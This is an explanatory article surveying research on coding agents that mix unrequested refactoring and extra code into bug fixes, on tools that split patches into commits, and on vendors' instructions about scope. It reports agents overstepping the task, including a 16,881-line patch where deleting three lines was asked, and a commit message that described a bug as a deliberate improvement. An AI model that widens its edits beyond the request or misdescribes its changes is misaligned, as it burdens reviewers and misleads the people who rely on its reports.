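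The greater variety in agents' refactoring is less meaningful than it looks, because the agents' patches contained 2,429 refactorings and the developers' only 224. Rare kinds therefore had about ten times as many chances to appear in the agents' patches. The variety also came from just one framework, SWE-agent, which gives the model the most freedom. Agents most often gave part of a long expression its own named variable, while developers more often moved lines into a new method, as the developer in the invoice example would do to share the discount calculation.

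RefactoringMiner doesn't distinguish cleanup from restructuring that the fix requires. In one patch for Gson, a Java library, it counted a new parameter as refactoring, although the developer's own fix added the same parameter. Tian and colleagues therefore used two AI models to classify each of the agents' refactorings as necessary or unnecessary. DeepSeek-V3.2 classified 46% as unnecessary and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%. No person checked these classifications, and the models didn't classify the developers' refactorings, so comparing only the cleanup by agents and developers could give a different result.

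### Refactoring and broken builds

Agent patches with refactoring were much less likely to compile than those without it, with an odds ratio of 0.42 after adjusting for issue difficulty, model, framework and patch size. If a patch without refactoring had a 50% chance of compiling, a similar patch with refactoring would have about a 30% chance.

Yet Tian and colleagues found no significant link between refactoring and solving the issue (odds ratio 1.09), which seems surprising because a patch that doesn't compile can't pass the tests. One likely explanation is that different kinds of refactoring had opposite effects. Patches that restructured methods had far lower odds of solving the issue (odds ratio 0.22), while patches with refactorings that removed something, such as an unused parameter, had higher odds (odds ratio 4.56). Another likely explanation is that some of the patches that didn't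 compile would have failed the tests anyway.

These findings don't show that tidying up breaks the build. In an example from the Java library jackson-databind, the issue called for a second version of a method, with one more parameter. Twenty-two agent patches solved it, much as the developer had. Another agent added the parameter to the existing method instead. Java required the class to keep that method in its original form, so the program didn't compile. RefactoringMiner recorded two refactorings in that patch, but the agent was attempting the requested feature, not tidying up.

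The researchers also took patches that hadn't solved their issues and had a model remove the refactorings judged unnecessary and repair the unsafe ones. The share of these patches that compiled rose from about 19% to 38%, averaged over the two models. This is better evidence that the refactorings caused some of the failures, though the model may also have corrected other mistakes while rewriting the patches.

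### How a runaway patch fits with a low average

The agent that changed 16,881 lines when asked to delete three was working on a GitHub project outside the 128 issues, so its patch isn't in the averages. The project's developers compared the result to a buffer overflow, a serious kind of security flaw. In another project, an agent only had to lengthen a timeout in an unreliable test. It added so much extra code that a developer replied that "defensive coding is not required in test code" and wanted it removed before the patch went further.

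In two of the agent patches for the 128 issues, OpenHands, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, reverted jackson-databind to older versions, changing 476 files in one patch and 111 in the other. RefactoringMiner wrongly counted these rollbacks as 1,122 refactorings, and Tian and colleagues sensibly excluded both patches. Including them would have raised the agents' average from 0.66 to 0.96 refactorings per patch, but the share of patches with refactoring would have stayed at about 21%.

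Agents that refactor less than a team's developers can therefore still occasionally produce a patch that nobody can review. Averages are a poor guide to that risk. A developer asked to delete three lines would probably notice that the change had outgrown the task well before it reached 89 files.

### Refactoring that the commit message leaves out

Benchmarks give an agent one issue at a time and nobody to consult. In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 14,998 agent commits from 1,613 real open-source Java projects. They found 51,412 refactorings, 18,801 of them (36.6%) in commits whose messages didn't mention refactoring. For example, a reviewer who reads the message "Include the last item in invoice_total" would not know from it that the commit also renames a variable.

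The true share is probably higher, because the researchers counted a message as mentioning refactoring if it matched any of 87 patterns, which include any word beginning with "fix", "add" or "chang". A commit called "Fix invoice total" would count, for example.

Horikawa and colleagues also report that commits with a matching message contain significantly more refactorings than the rest. This is largely true by definition, because they required every commit in the first group to contain at least one refactoring, while most commits in the second contain none. Among commits with any refactoring, their totals work out to about eight refactorings per commit when a matching message announced the refactoring and ten when it didn't.

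These figures can't show that agents are worse than people at describing their changes. The study gives no comparable figure for human commits, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that programmers often leave refactoring out of their commit messages too. It's also unclear what the agents had been asked to do, or how much a person edited before committing. OpenAI's Codex accounts for 89% of the commits.

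When the message did match, the most common refactoring was renaming a variable. It made up 7.6% of the agents' refactorings, compared with 3.3% in an earlier study of people. Removing duplication was the main purpose of 1.1% of these commits, compared with 13.7% for developers in earlier research at Microsoft. So an agent working on the invoice code seems more likely to rename `tax` than to merge the discount calculation with the one in `refund_total`.

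### What newer agents add

Studies from 2026 mostly measure the size of agents' patches, which is a poor measure of cleanup. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung et al., 2026) compared 28 systems with human developers on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 Python tasks. The median system's successful patches changed 122% more lines than the developers' patches.

Goel and colleagues found a similar gap with 18 newer models, whose patches typically changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers'. But most of the additions were tests. Outside test files, the ratio fell to 1.09, and it was 0.86 for code alone, without documentation or comments.

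Most of the unneeded code that agents wrote wasn't cleanup either. Goel and colleagues ran the program with and without each block that the undo-and-retest procedure had marked as unneeded, and its behavior differed in 89% of cases, for example by raising an error on an input that the issue never mentioned. Correct refactoring doesn't change behavior, so any such refactoring must be among the remaining unneeded blocks. Only about 11% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, so those remaining would be little more than 1% of the total.

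However, the procedure misses some cleanup because it undoes one block at a time. Suppose an agent fixes the invoice bug and renames `tax` to `subtotal` in the same patch. The diff has two blocks, one at the top of the function and one at the bottom. Undoing the top block brings back the bug, and undoing the bottom block leaves half the function using a name that no longer exists, so the tests fail either way. The procedure would classify both blocks as necessary and miss the rename.

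The unneeded share of code blocks also varied widely between models on the same Python tasks, from about 5% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 24% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five languages, the share was about 20% for agents and 21% for developers. Models that solved more of the DeepSWE tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted small bugs in 400 working Python functions, so they knew the smallest repair in advance. One bug, an off-by-one error like the one in `invoice_total`, needed only a one-line change. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly to validate and convert the inputs. Across the models that reliably fixed this bug, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60. The researchers then audited 100 of the most heavily edited repairs from the whole set. Of those they could judge, 82%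 contained unnecessary edits, and the rest were valid alternative fixes.

Asking these models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut their average excess editing by about a third, and slightly more of their repairs worked. Luo and colleagues found that similar instructions barely helped on whole codebases, where an agent has many more places to make unneeded changes.

The strongest evidence that agents drift into unrelated work comes from *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares successful patches with the developers' versions after removing tests, new files and everything except Python code. For every model, more than 15% of patches were still over 1.5 times as long as the developers' versions, and newer models tended to write longer patches. Two AI judges attributed 50% to 65% of the longer patches to "scope creep",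 which covers reformatting and edits to unrelated files, but also features nobody requested.

The judges were likely to reach that verdict because they were told to assume that the developer's patch was "the minimal, optimal solution" and to give at least one reason why the agent's was longer. Any change to a file that the developer hadn't touched counted as scope creep. In a separate check of how the patches behaved, the judges found unrelated changes in a little over 10%, which is probably closer to the rate of clear-cut mixing. Wang and colleagues also report average lengths, which a few very large patches can push up, while Goel and colleagues report median ratios.

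Extra edits can also come from an agent that reviews the work. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a system in which one AI model critiques another's plan. One task was to add an option to a function that writes tables in the astronomy library Astropy. Working alone, the agent solved it in 24 lines. When a reviewer raised the case of a user calling a different function, the agent wrote a 32-line patch that also removed an existing variable and failed the tests.

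### Why maintainers turn down agents' pull requests

Maintainers seldom give scope as the reason for rejecting an agent's pull request. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classified 600 rejections by hand and put only 24 of them (4%) under unwanted features, a category that includes excessive or unnecessary changes. In a different sample of 353, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) attributes 36% to visible failures such as broken tests and 31% to process problems such as duplicates and inactivity. The remaining third had no identifiable reason, though some of those maintainers may have been put off by the size of the diff.

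Some evidence suggests that they do. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes research in which larger pull requests were less likely to be merged, whichever agent wrote them. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) gives median sizes of 81 to 293 changed lines for most categories of rejected fix, which is a lot to review for a bug fix. In the sample for *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), every pull request that maintainers rejected for its size came from an agent. One of these served several purposes and ended with a promise to split it into smaller ones. But a large pull request doesn't necessarily mix purposes. The 200-line rename of `sales_tax` had only one, and agents that write more tests also submit larger pull requests.

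Maintainers also reject patches that pass every test. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that project maintainers would not have merged roughly half of such patches, written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers sorted their reasons into three groups, which The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes as poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to do the basic job. Unrequested cleanup could fall under either of the first two, so the results don't show how often it led to a rejection.

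A maintainer who likes the fix can ask for the other changes to be removed, as the developer with the timeout did. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45% of agents' pull requests needed changes after review, most often to correct bugs, refactoring or documentation. They advise developers to demand "commit hygiene", with cleanup in its own commit or pull request.

### Grading agents on scope

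An agent can reformat a file without losing points on SWE-bench Verified, as long as the tests pass. Cognition, a coding company, has a stricter benchmark called FrontierCode. Open-source maintainers wrote its tasks from their own projects and defined what they would merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* lists "scope discipline" among the grading criteria, along with correctness, test quality, style and the standards of the codebase.

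Hyrax (2026), another software vendor, describes the scope checks as automatic tests of the diff's size, which files it touches and how close together the edits are. By that account, a model that follows the boy scout rule and refactors neighboring code while fixing a bug fails the criterion, even if the refactoring is correct.

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the next version as combining hidden tests with a maintainer's list of requirements, including project conventions. Version 2.0, released in October 2026, still measures whether a maintainer would merge the change, so scope presumably still counts. But an overall score doesn't show how many patches failed because of scope, since a model could lose most of its marks for incorrect code and hardly any for unrequested cleanup.

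### Are people the right standard?

Comparing agents with developers is a fair way to tell whether agents are worse than their human colleagues, and older agents weren't worse on refactoring. But developers themselves break the single-purpose rule in at least one bug fix in ten, by the strictest count, so agents can match them without following the rule.

The comparison is also uneven. The developers' patches in these benchmarks are the versions that projects accepted, often after a reviewer had asked for changes. Reviewers may have requested some of the refactoring in them. The agents' patches are first attempts, and METR points out that its agents had no chance to respond to feedback.

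Even if agents mix refactoring into a smaller share of their patches than developers do, they can make more work for reviewers by writing more patches. Suppose a team's developers write 100 patches a month, and agents that replace them write 300. At the rates Tian and colleagues measured, about 37 of the developers' patches would have refactoring mixed in, compared with about 64 of the agents'. Reviewers would have 27 more mixed patches to read each month.

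A project's own rules are a more useful standard, though they vary between projects. The kernel's maintainers would want every cleanup in a separate patch, so both 21% and 37% are too high for them. CPython's maintainers tolerate some tidying of code that a fix already touches, and might accept many of the same patches. Neither project's rule would allow the extra changes made by the agent that only had to lengthen a timeout.

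## Can coding agents divide their work into single-purpose commits?

If a project wants every cleanup in its own commit, an agent could still write all its changes at once and separate them before review. Agents can do this up to a point. They nearly always produce commits that apply in order without conflicts, and the better agents group changes somewhat as developers do. But the program often doesn't run at intermediate commits unless something checks it after each one.

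It isn't clear how much agents split their work without being asked. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares 31,268 closed pull requests by agents with 6,135 by people. The median agent pull request had one commit, and the median human one had two. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found only limited differences, with agents using slightly more commits later in the period it covered. Neither count shows whether the commits were single-purpose.

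### Earlier attempts to automate untangling

Researchers have been writing programs to untangle commits for more than a decade. According to Zhu and colleagues, the first ones followed hand-written rules, such as grouping edits that define and use the same variable. Later programs learned from features of the edits. Seven developers used one of these, EpiceaUntangler by Dias and colleagues, for two weeks. Its groupings had a median success rate of 91% and an average of 75%. More recent programs turn a commit into a graph of connected pieces of code and divide the graph.

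Connected edits can have different purposes. Zhu and colleagues describe a commit that changed the declaration of a variable called `pw` to stop a compiler warning and corrected a call to the wrong function. Both edits involve `pw`, so a program that only follows connections in the code would group them. Their system, ATOMIZER, uses a language model to describe the purpose of each edit, groups edits with matching purposes, and has a second agent review the groups. In tests on C# code, it put 57% of changed statements in the right group, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method.

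Zhu and colleagues ran these tests on artificial tangles, which researchers make by combining separate commits. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025), which describes another system built from language models, also used artificial tangles. *GitGoodBench* (Lindenbauer, Bogomolov and Zharov, 2025) used real sequences of commits but limited the task to changes within one file. An AI judge compared the commits made by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with the developers' own. It preferred GPT-4o's in 23% of cases, counting only those where it gave the same answer whichever set of commits came first.

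### A benchmark made from real work

*AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026) is a more realistic test. It uses 800 diffs selected from the histories of 10 Python projects, each made by combining two to eight consecutive commits by the same author, with no more than 48 hours between one commit and the next. The median diff has 12 hunks in 6 files.

Each agent received the combined diff and the code from before the changes, but not the original commits or their messages. It had to assign every hunk to exactly one commit, choose the number of commits, and order them so that each applied on top of the last. The agent couldn't change the code, so the final version was the same however it divided the work.

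Assigning whole hunks cannot separate changes that share a hunk, such as the repair and the renaming of `tax` in the invoice example. Mixed hunks were rare in the benchmark, where 97.7% of hunks came entirely from one commit.

Lin and colleagues scored the results in three ways:

- **Whether the sequence applies.** This is the share of steps at which the commits so far apply without a conflict.
- **How closely the grouping matches the developer's.** The score is the adjusted Rand index, a standard measure of agreement between two groupings.
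- **Whether undoing one commit confines the breakage.** The researchers undid each commit separately in the finished code and reran the tests. The score is the share of the resulting test failures that appeared when they undid one particular commit and no other.

The adjusted Rand index compares two groupings of hunks across every pair of hunks. The groupings agree on a pair if both put the two hunks in the same commit or both put them in different commits. The index corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so identical groupings score 1 and chance-level agreement scores 0.

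Suppose a developer divided 12 hunks evenly between two commits, and an agent moved two hunks from the first commit into the second. Twelve hunks make 66 pairs, and the groupings agree on 46 of them, or 70%. Random groupings with the same commit sizes would agree on about 50%, so the index is:

(0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

Two misplaced hunks out of 12 are therefore enough to bring the score down to 0.40. The four combinations of model and agent software that the researchers tested had average scores around that level:

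| Who divided the diff | Match with the developer's grouping | Share of failures confined to one commit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| GLM-5 in Claude Code | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Kimi K2.5 in Claude Code | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| The original developers | 1, by definition | 0.92 |

Every method except random grouping scored at least 0.988 on whether its commit sequences applied, but this is a very low bar because a single commit containing the whole diff always applies. Matching the developers was harder, and a simple rule of one commit per file scored 0.34, higher than both MiniMax and Kimi. Only 550 of Kimi's 800 answers assigned every hunk exactly once, as the task required, compared with 798 of GPT-5.4's, and the researchers had to correct the rest before scoring them.

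Large diffs widened the gap between models. On the hardest fifth of the benchmark, GPT-5.4 still scored 0.41 but Kimi fell to 0.12.

Lin and colleagues also ran a simple untangling program on real diffs and on artificial tangles with the same number of commits. It scored 0.33 higher on the artificial ones. Artificial tangles combine commits from unrelated pieces of work, which tend to touch different files and use different names, while one person's work over a couple of days often overlaps. So earlier results, including ATOMIZER's 57%, probably overstate how well those programs would do on real commits.

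### Common mistakes, and reasonable disagreements

One diff in the benchmark combined a timeout fix, a refactoring of the code that reads a program's options, and a version number update. The timeout fix changed a source file, a type definition file and a test, and the refactoring changed the same source file. Making one commit per file would mix the fix with the refactoring and split the fix across three commits.

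Agents often made similar mistakes, grouping unrelated edits because the edits were in the same file or attaching a test to the nearest edit rather than the one it tested. With a tool that showed dependencies between hunks and warned about likely mix-ups, MiniMax's score rose by 0.08 and Kimi's by 0.05, while GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 scored about the same.

A grouping that differs from the developer's isn't necessarily a mistake. Developers may disagree about whether to keep a small cleanup with the bug fix that prompted it. If the cleanup is a renamed variable, Google's rules would allow it in the same change as the fix, while the kernel's would require a separate one. An agent that followed one project's convention could therefore score lower on a diff from a project that uses the other.

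GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 matched each other (0.59) better than either matched the developers. They may have chosen sensible alternatives to the developers' commits, or may share the same bad habits. Lin and colleagues didn't ask a second developer to divide the same diffs, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

The breakage measure helps because it doesn't depend on how the developer grouped the hunks. GPT-5.4 did almost exactly as well as the developers, which suggests that many of its departures from their grouping were harmless. However, the score could be calculated for only 151 of the 800 diffs, using only tests that the diff itself had changed. Putting everything in a single commit would also confine every failure to that commit, so a high score means little unless the agent has divided the work.

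### Keeping the program running

A sequence of commits can apply at every step and still break the program along the way. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, give an example in which a patch adjusts a program's logging and also switches its default backend from `local` to `sqlite`. In simplified form, the code for the backend starts like this:

```python
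BACKENDS = {"local": LocalBackend}
DEFAULT_BACKEND = "local"
backend = BACKENDS[DEFAULT_BACKEND]
```

The patch replaces the `local` entry in the first line with one for `sqlite`, and changes the default in the second line to match. The third line runs as soon as the program loads the file. If a commit changes only the first line, the program looks for `local` in a list that contains only `sqlite`, and stops with an error. Changing only the second line also fails, because the list still contains only `local`. The two edits therefore have to share a commit, but the logging change can have its own.

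A developer writing this change by hand could do it in three working steps, by adding `sqlite` next to `local`, switching the default and then removing `local`. An agent that can only assign whole hunks can't do this, because the removal and the addition are in the same hunk.

Jiang and colleagues built a system called RucTangle that checks for such problems:

1. An agent reads the patch and the project, then proposes an ordered list of commits with messages. It can divide an edit that serves several purposes, such as a new file with several features.
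2. A program confirms that the plan uses every edit exactly once. It applies the commits in order and checks after each one that the project's tests load.
3. If a version fails, the program tries putting the commits in a different order.
4. If that doesn't work, the agent sees the error and gets up to two chances to revise the plan.
5. If the version still fails, the program merges the commit with the next one, and keeps merging until the result runs.

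The researchers tried this on 131 patches written by Claude Opus 4.6, with a median of 21 hunks in 7 files. Every version in every RucTangle history passed the check, but this was guaranteed because the researchers used only patches whose final version ran, and the system can always fall back on merging everything into the original patch. The number of commits is more informative. RucTangle produced a median of eight commits per patch and left only one patch whole, so it rarely had to merge everything.

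Four other methods, which didn't run the code after each commit, left at least one version that wouldn't load in 20.6% to 37.4% of their histories. Committing each hunk separately did worst. The other three were one commit per file, a version of ATOMIZER that the researchers adapted for Python, and Armchr, an open-source tool that divides patches. RucTangle took under five minutes per patch on average, so the tedium of splitting a large patch is no longer much of a reason to leave it whole.

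Loading the tests is a weaker requirement than passing them. Suppose a commit changed `tax` to `subtotal` on the first line of `invoice_total` and left the old name in the rest of the function. Python would still load the file and would fail only when something called the function. Jiang and colleagues therefore also counted tests that broke temporarily during the sequence. On average, 1.7% of tests did so in RucTangle's histories, compared with 16% to 32% in the others.

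The evaluation of RucTangle measured only indirectly whether each commit had a single purpose, by looking at how the tests that the patch made pass were spread across the commits. In an average RucTangle history, one commit accounted for 55% of those tests, compared with 61% to 74% for the other methods. This suggests that RucTangle separated the work somewhat better, but a history of eight commits could still contain fewer or more than eight purposes.

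### Do divided histories help agents repair bugs?

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the commits were useful. They collected 453 agent-written patches that had broken tests which used to pass, and asked two other models to repair the damage. Every attempt started from the same faulty code. Some agents also received a history that divided the faulty patch into commits. A repair counted as successful if it fixed all the broken tests without breaking any others. Each model made three attempts per patch:

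| History supplied | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.9% | 30.8% |
| Armchr | 28.8% | 31.3% |
| ATOMIZER | 28.8% | 32.3% |
| RucTangle, with a suspect commit | 31.3% | 36.0% |

RucTangle raised the success rate by 4.4 percentage points for Qwen and 5.2 for Nemotron. Jiang and colleagues also tested four more models on 150 of the patches, with one attempt each. With RucTangle, MiMo-V2.6-Flash repaired 54 patches, up from 44 without it, and Qwen3.7-Flash repaired 80, up from 75. DeepSeek-V4-Flash repaired 92 with or without it, and GPT-6-Luna fell from 75 to 73. The smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

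All six models fixed the original failures more often with RucTangle, but five of them also broke other tests more often. GPT-6-Luna fixed all the original failures in 79.3% of attempts, up from 70.7%, but it broke other tests in 43.3% of attempts, up from 34.0%. A team that reran only the tests that had been failing would have overestimated the benefit.

### The history or the suspect commit?

Agents with RucTangle's history had an extra advantage because the researchers told them which commit was the likely cause of the test failures. Every version in that history ran, so the researchers could use bisection to find where the tests began to fail. Agents with the other histories weren't told a likely cause, and they couldn't run the search themselves because the researchers had blocked the commands for checking out earlier versions.

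The other two histories give a rough idea of how much a divided history helps by itself. They raised Qwen's success rate by 1.9 points and Nemotron's by 0.5 and 1.5. If RucTangle's history alone helped about as much, the suspect commit would account for more than half of Qwen's gain and at least 70% of Nemotron's. But RucTangle's history may have helped more than the others. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the system as a whole and can't separate the effects of its parts.

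In another test, neighboring commits were merged at random until each history had half as many. Nemotron's success rate on 150 patches fell from 34.9% to 31.8%. Merging makes the suspect commit larger and the history less detailed, so either change could explain the drop.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HAFixAgent*, come closer to isolating the value of history. They told agents exactly which lines were faulty, so the agents didn't need history to locate the bug, and then added information from the commit that had last changed those lines. For the strongest model, the most helpful form of history raised the number of bugs fixed by 4.4% (about 23 bugs) on a set of 854 Java bugs and by 1.1% (about 4 bugs) on a set of 501 Python bugs. For weaker models, the increase was as large as 64.3%. So when the faulty lines are given, a strong model seems to gain little from the history, while a weaker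 one may gain a lot. The study used developers' existing commits and didn't test whether dividing them more carefully would help.

Even if most of the gain in Jiang's experiment came from the suspect commit, splitting the patch made it possible to find one. But bisection only needs commits to be small and runnable, not single-purpose. Splitting the same patches into equally small, runnable pieces without regard to purpose might help agents just as much, but the researchers didn't test this.

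### When the commit message is wrong

In some of the experiment's repairs, a commit message helped. One faulty patch, in a Python library for handling XML, had added a call that marked part of a document as processed. The call also erased that part's contents, and the patch had put it before the code that read them. In one attempt without the history, Qwen deleted the call, which fixed the failing test but broke three others. In an attempt with the history, Qwen found the reason for the call in the commit message and moved the call after the code that read the contents, without breaking anything.

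A commit message can also mislead an agent. Another patch deleted the code that put line breaks at the end of a program's help text, which caused eight tests to fail. Bisection led to the right commit and the diff showed the deletion, but the commit message called the line breaks "redundant". In one attempt, Qwen repeatedly proposed restoring the deleted code, then went back to the message and questioned whether the tests should change instead. It reached its step limit without editing anything. In a second attempt with the same message, it raised similar doubts but eventually restored the code and fixed all eight tests.

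A different model had written the faulty code, so the agent that wrote the message had only the finished patch and the project to work from. It had to infer why the line breaks were gone, and it described a bug as a deliberate improvement. This is a serious weakness of writing the history afterward. Someone who runs `git blame` two years later wants the real reason for a change, and a plausible guess could be worse than no explanation.

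An agent that commits as it works would at least have its reasons for each change available. But Lin and colleagues point out that commits made along the way can also record misunderstandings and abandoned attempts, so they tested only finished diffs.

### Do people benefit?

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it is still untested whether agent-made splits help human reviewers. In their experiment, di Biase and colleagues used a change of about 100 lines that they had divided into two pull requests themselves. RucTangle divided much larger patches, with a median of 350 added lines, so reviewers might benefit more from the separation. However, they would also have to navigate about eight commits instead of two pull requests.

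According to Cognition's *Introducing Stacked PRs in Devin* (2026), its coding agent, Devin, now divides large tasks into a series of pull requests that build on one another. It can also divide an existing pull request that is too large to review. If the steps wouldn't make sense separately, Devin submits the work as one pull request.

In an example from Cognition, 2,942 changed lines become five pull requests of roughly 390 to 780 lines each. These should be easier to review than the original, but each is still several times the 100 lines that Google says is usually fine. The test suite is in the last of the five, though Google recommends submitting tests with the code they cover. Cognition doesn't report whether reviewers found more bugs or finished sooner.

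GitHub's *Stack AI-generated code in pull requests* recommends deciding how to divide the work before the agent writes any code. This avoids untangling a finished diff, and a person can correct the plan before the agent starts. Planning ahead suits features better than cleanup, because nobody can plan a commit for a misleading name that the agent hasn't found yet. An agent that comes across `tax` halfway through the invoice repair would have to add a commit to the plan or leave the name alone.

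## What do the makers of coding agents tell them about unrequested cleanup?

An agent that comes across the misleading name `tax` already has instructions from several sources. The company behind the model trained it to follow certain principles, and whoever built the agent wrote a system prompt, which the model receives before any request. The team may also keep an instruction file in the repository, and the developer has typed a request. Anthropic's published instructions are more explicit about leaving nearby code alone, while OpenAI's put more emphasis on completing the task.

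### Fix it, report it or ignore it

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. When a user asks for one bug to be repaired, the document wants Claude to mention any others it finds, "but not necessarily fix" them. In the invoice example, Claude would restore the missing item and tell the developer that `sales_tax` drops fractions of a cent.

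This instruction illustrates one of several things that Claude should consider in any request:

- Immediate desires are the specific result the person wants, which Claude should interpret neither too literally nor too liberally.
- Final goals are the reasons behind the request. The advice about other bugs belongs here, because someone who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work.
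- Background desiderata are preferences the person may never mention, such as staying in the same programming language.
- Autonomy is the person's right to decide. Claude can object to the way a user wants to fix a bug, but should then fix it that way.

For the rounding bug, these considerations conflict. The developer presumably wants correct totals but asked only about the missing item, and the company should decide whether some customers pay a cent more. Reporting the bug is consistent with all of these, though the words "not necessarily" still allow Claude to fix it. If the developer had asked for correct invoice totals, the rounding would be part of the task. Where a request is ambiguous, Claude should ask.

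The passage covers bugs but not cleanup. Its closest example is a user who wants an essay to flow better and probably doesn't want its content changed. By analogy, someone who asks for a one-line repair probably doesn't want the whole file reformatted. The analogy is less helpful for deciding whether they would object to a single renamed variable.

Anthropic told Claude Code, its coding agent, to make only changes that were "directly requested or clearly necessary." The instruction appears in a system prompt that a developer captured on December 9, 2025, and published as *Claude Code System Prompt*. The prompt also included the sentence "A bug fix doesn't need surrounding code cleaned up," and Anthropic used it to tell the agent not to add comments or type annotations to code it hadn't changed. "Clearly necessary" covers edits that the fix requires, but it's less clear whether it includes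 preparatory refactoring.

The captured prompt included an instruction to keep responses short, but none to report the problems the agent left alone. An agent that followed only this prompt could therefore fix the invoice and never mention the rounding bug.

OpenAI's guidance on unrelated bugs has changed. In an early prompt, OpenAI told its coding agent, Codex, to ignore unrelated bugs and broken tests because fixing them wasn't the agent's responsibility. The prompt in *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* has no rule about unrelated bugs. It tells the agent to address the root cause, not just "a narrow slice", and to keep behavior consistent across the application. If `refund_total` contained the same faulty loop, an agent following this prompt would have good reason to fix both functions, even if the customer complained only about invoices.

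The two companies also give different advice on duplication. OpenAI wants Codex to look for existing code before writing more, and to reuse it or extract a shared function instead of duplicating it. In the captured prompt, Anthropic preferred "three similar lines of code" to a premature abstraction. The duplicated discount block is three lines long. If a developer asked for a new `quote_total` function with the same discount, Codex's prompt would steer it toward moving the calculation into a shared function, while Claude Code's prompt might lead it to write a third copy.

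OpenAI tells Codex not to promise broad refactors unless it will do them immediately, and otherwise to label them as optional next steps so the user can decide. This instruction doesn't settle what to do about a bad variable name, since renaming a variable isn't a broad refactor.

Applied to the four problems in the invoice code, the instructions give these answers:

| What the agent noticed | Claude's constitution, January 2026 | Claude Code prompt, December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex prompt |
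| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Misleading name | No specific rule | Leave it | No specific rule |
| (b) Duplicated block | No specific rule | Leave it | Reuse or share code when adding more; otherwise no specific rule |
| (c) Rounding bug | Report it, and possibly fix it | Leave it, by implication | No specific rule |
| (d) Formatting | No specific rule | Leave it | Follow the existing formatting |

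### From rules to judgment

Anthropic has since cut over 80% of the Claude Code prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, as it describes in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 24, 2026). Anthropic doesn't say in the article whether the rule about surrounding cleanup survived. The article's example of the old text concerns comments and planning documents.

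In place of those rules, Anthropic now tells Claude to write "code that reads like the surrounding code", with similar naming and a similar number of comments. This instruction doesn't cover whether to change existing code, so an agent could match the style of the billing file and still rename `tax`.

Anthropic found "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations after the cut. This is weak evidence about scope, because the article doesn't say whether the evaluations penalized unrequested edits.

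Anthropic's old rules limiting comments were sometimes wrong, since some complex code needs long comments, but Anthropic accepted this because older models so often wrote incorrect ones. The rules also conflicted with other instructions. In transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic found single requests that told the agent both to leave documentation "as appropriate" and to add no comments. Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but this took more reasoning.

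Askell and colleagues argue more broadly for judgment because rules can't anticipate every situation. They favor firm rules when mistakes would be severe, when a model's judgment may be unreliable, or when flexibility would make it easier to manipulate. Judged by the severity of a mistake, a firm rule makes more sense for the rounding bug than for the variable name, which is easier to change back.

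They also worry that training a model on a narrow rule can affect its behavior elsewhere. Their example is a model that learns to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help. Such a model might learn to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs. A model trained to ignore every unrelated bug might similarly learn to neglect users' wider goals, but this is speculative. The concern is about training, and a rule in a system prompt doesn't retrain the model.

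OpenAI moved in the same direction when it updated its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company calls for its models to use good judgment in situations that instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. This doesn't settle who can authorize a coding agent to do extra work.

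### Who can widen the task

Anthropic lets operators, who build products with Claude, restrict what Claude does for the users of those products. A company could therefore deploy a coding agent that edits only the files named in a request, and could prevent its developers from lifting that limit.

Text that Claude finds while working doesn't have the same authority. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat instructions in documents and tool results as information, not commands. A comment such as `TODO: share this with refund_total` would be evidence that somebody once wanted the cleanup, but not that the current user had asked for it.

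In its explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects, meaning consequences beyond the result the user wanted. In the previous year's edition of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions where appropriate. Renaming `tax` because the developer would probably like the new name depends on such an assumption, though a wrong guess would do little harm.

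The 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec gives users more explicit control. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a changelog entry that moves "Control and communicate side effects" from root level, which OpenAI reserves for its own instructions, to user level, where users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but notes Claude Opus's assessment that it has no practical effect, given what users could already do. Either way, a developer who wants an agent to tidy the whole billing file can ask for that.

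Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also expanded its guidance on controlling and communicating side effects. Agents' commit messages often don't mention refactoring, so telling users about cleanup matters even when it is harmless.

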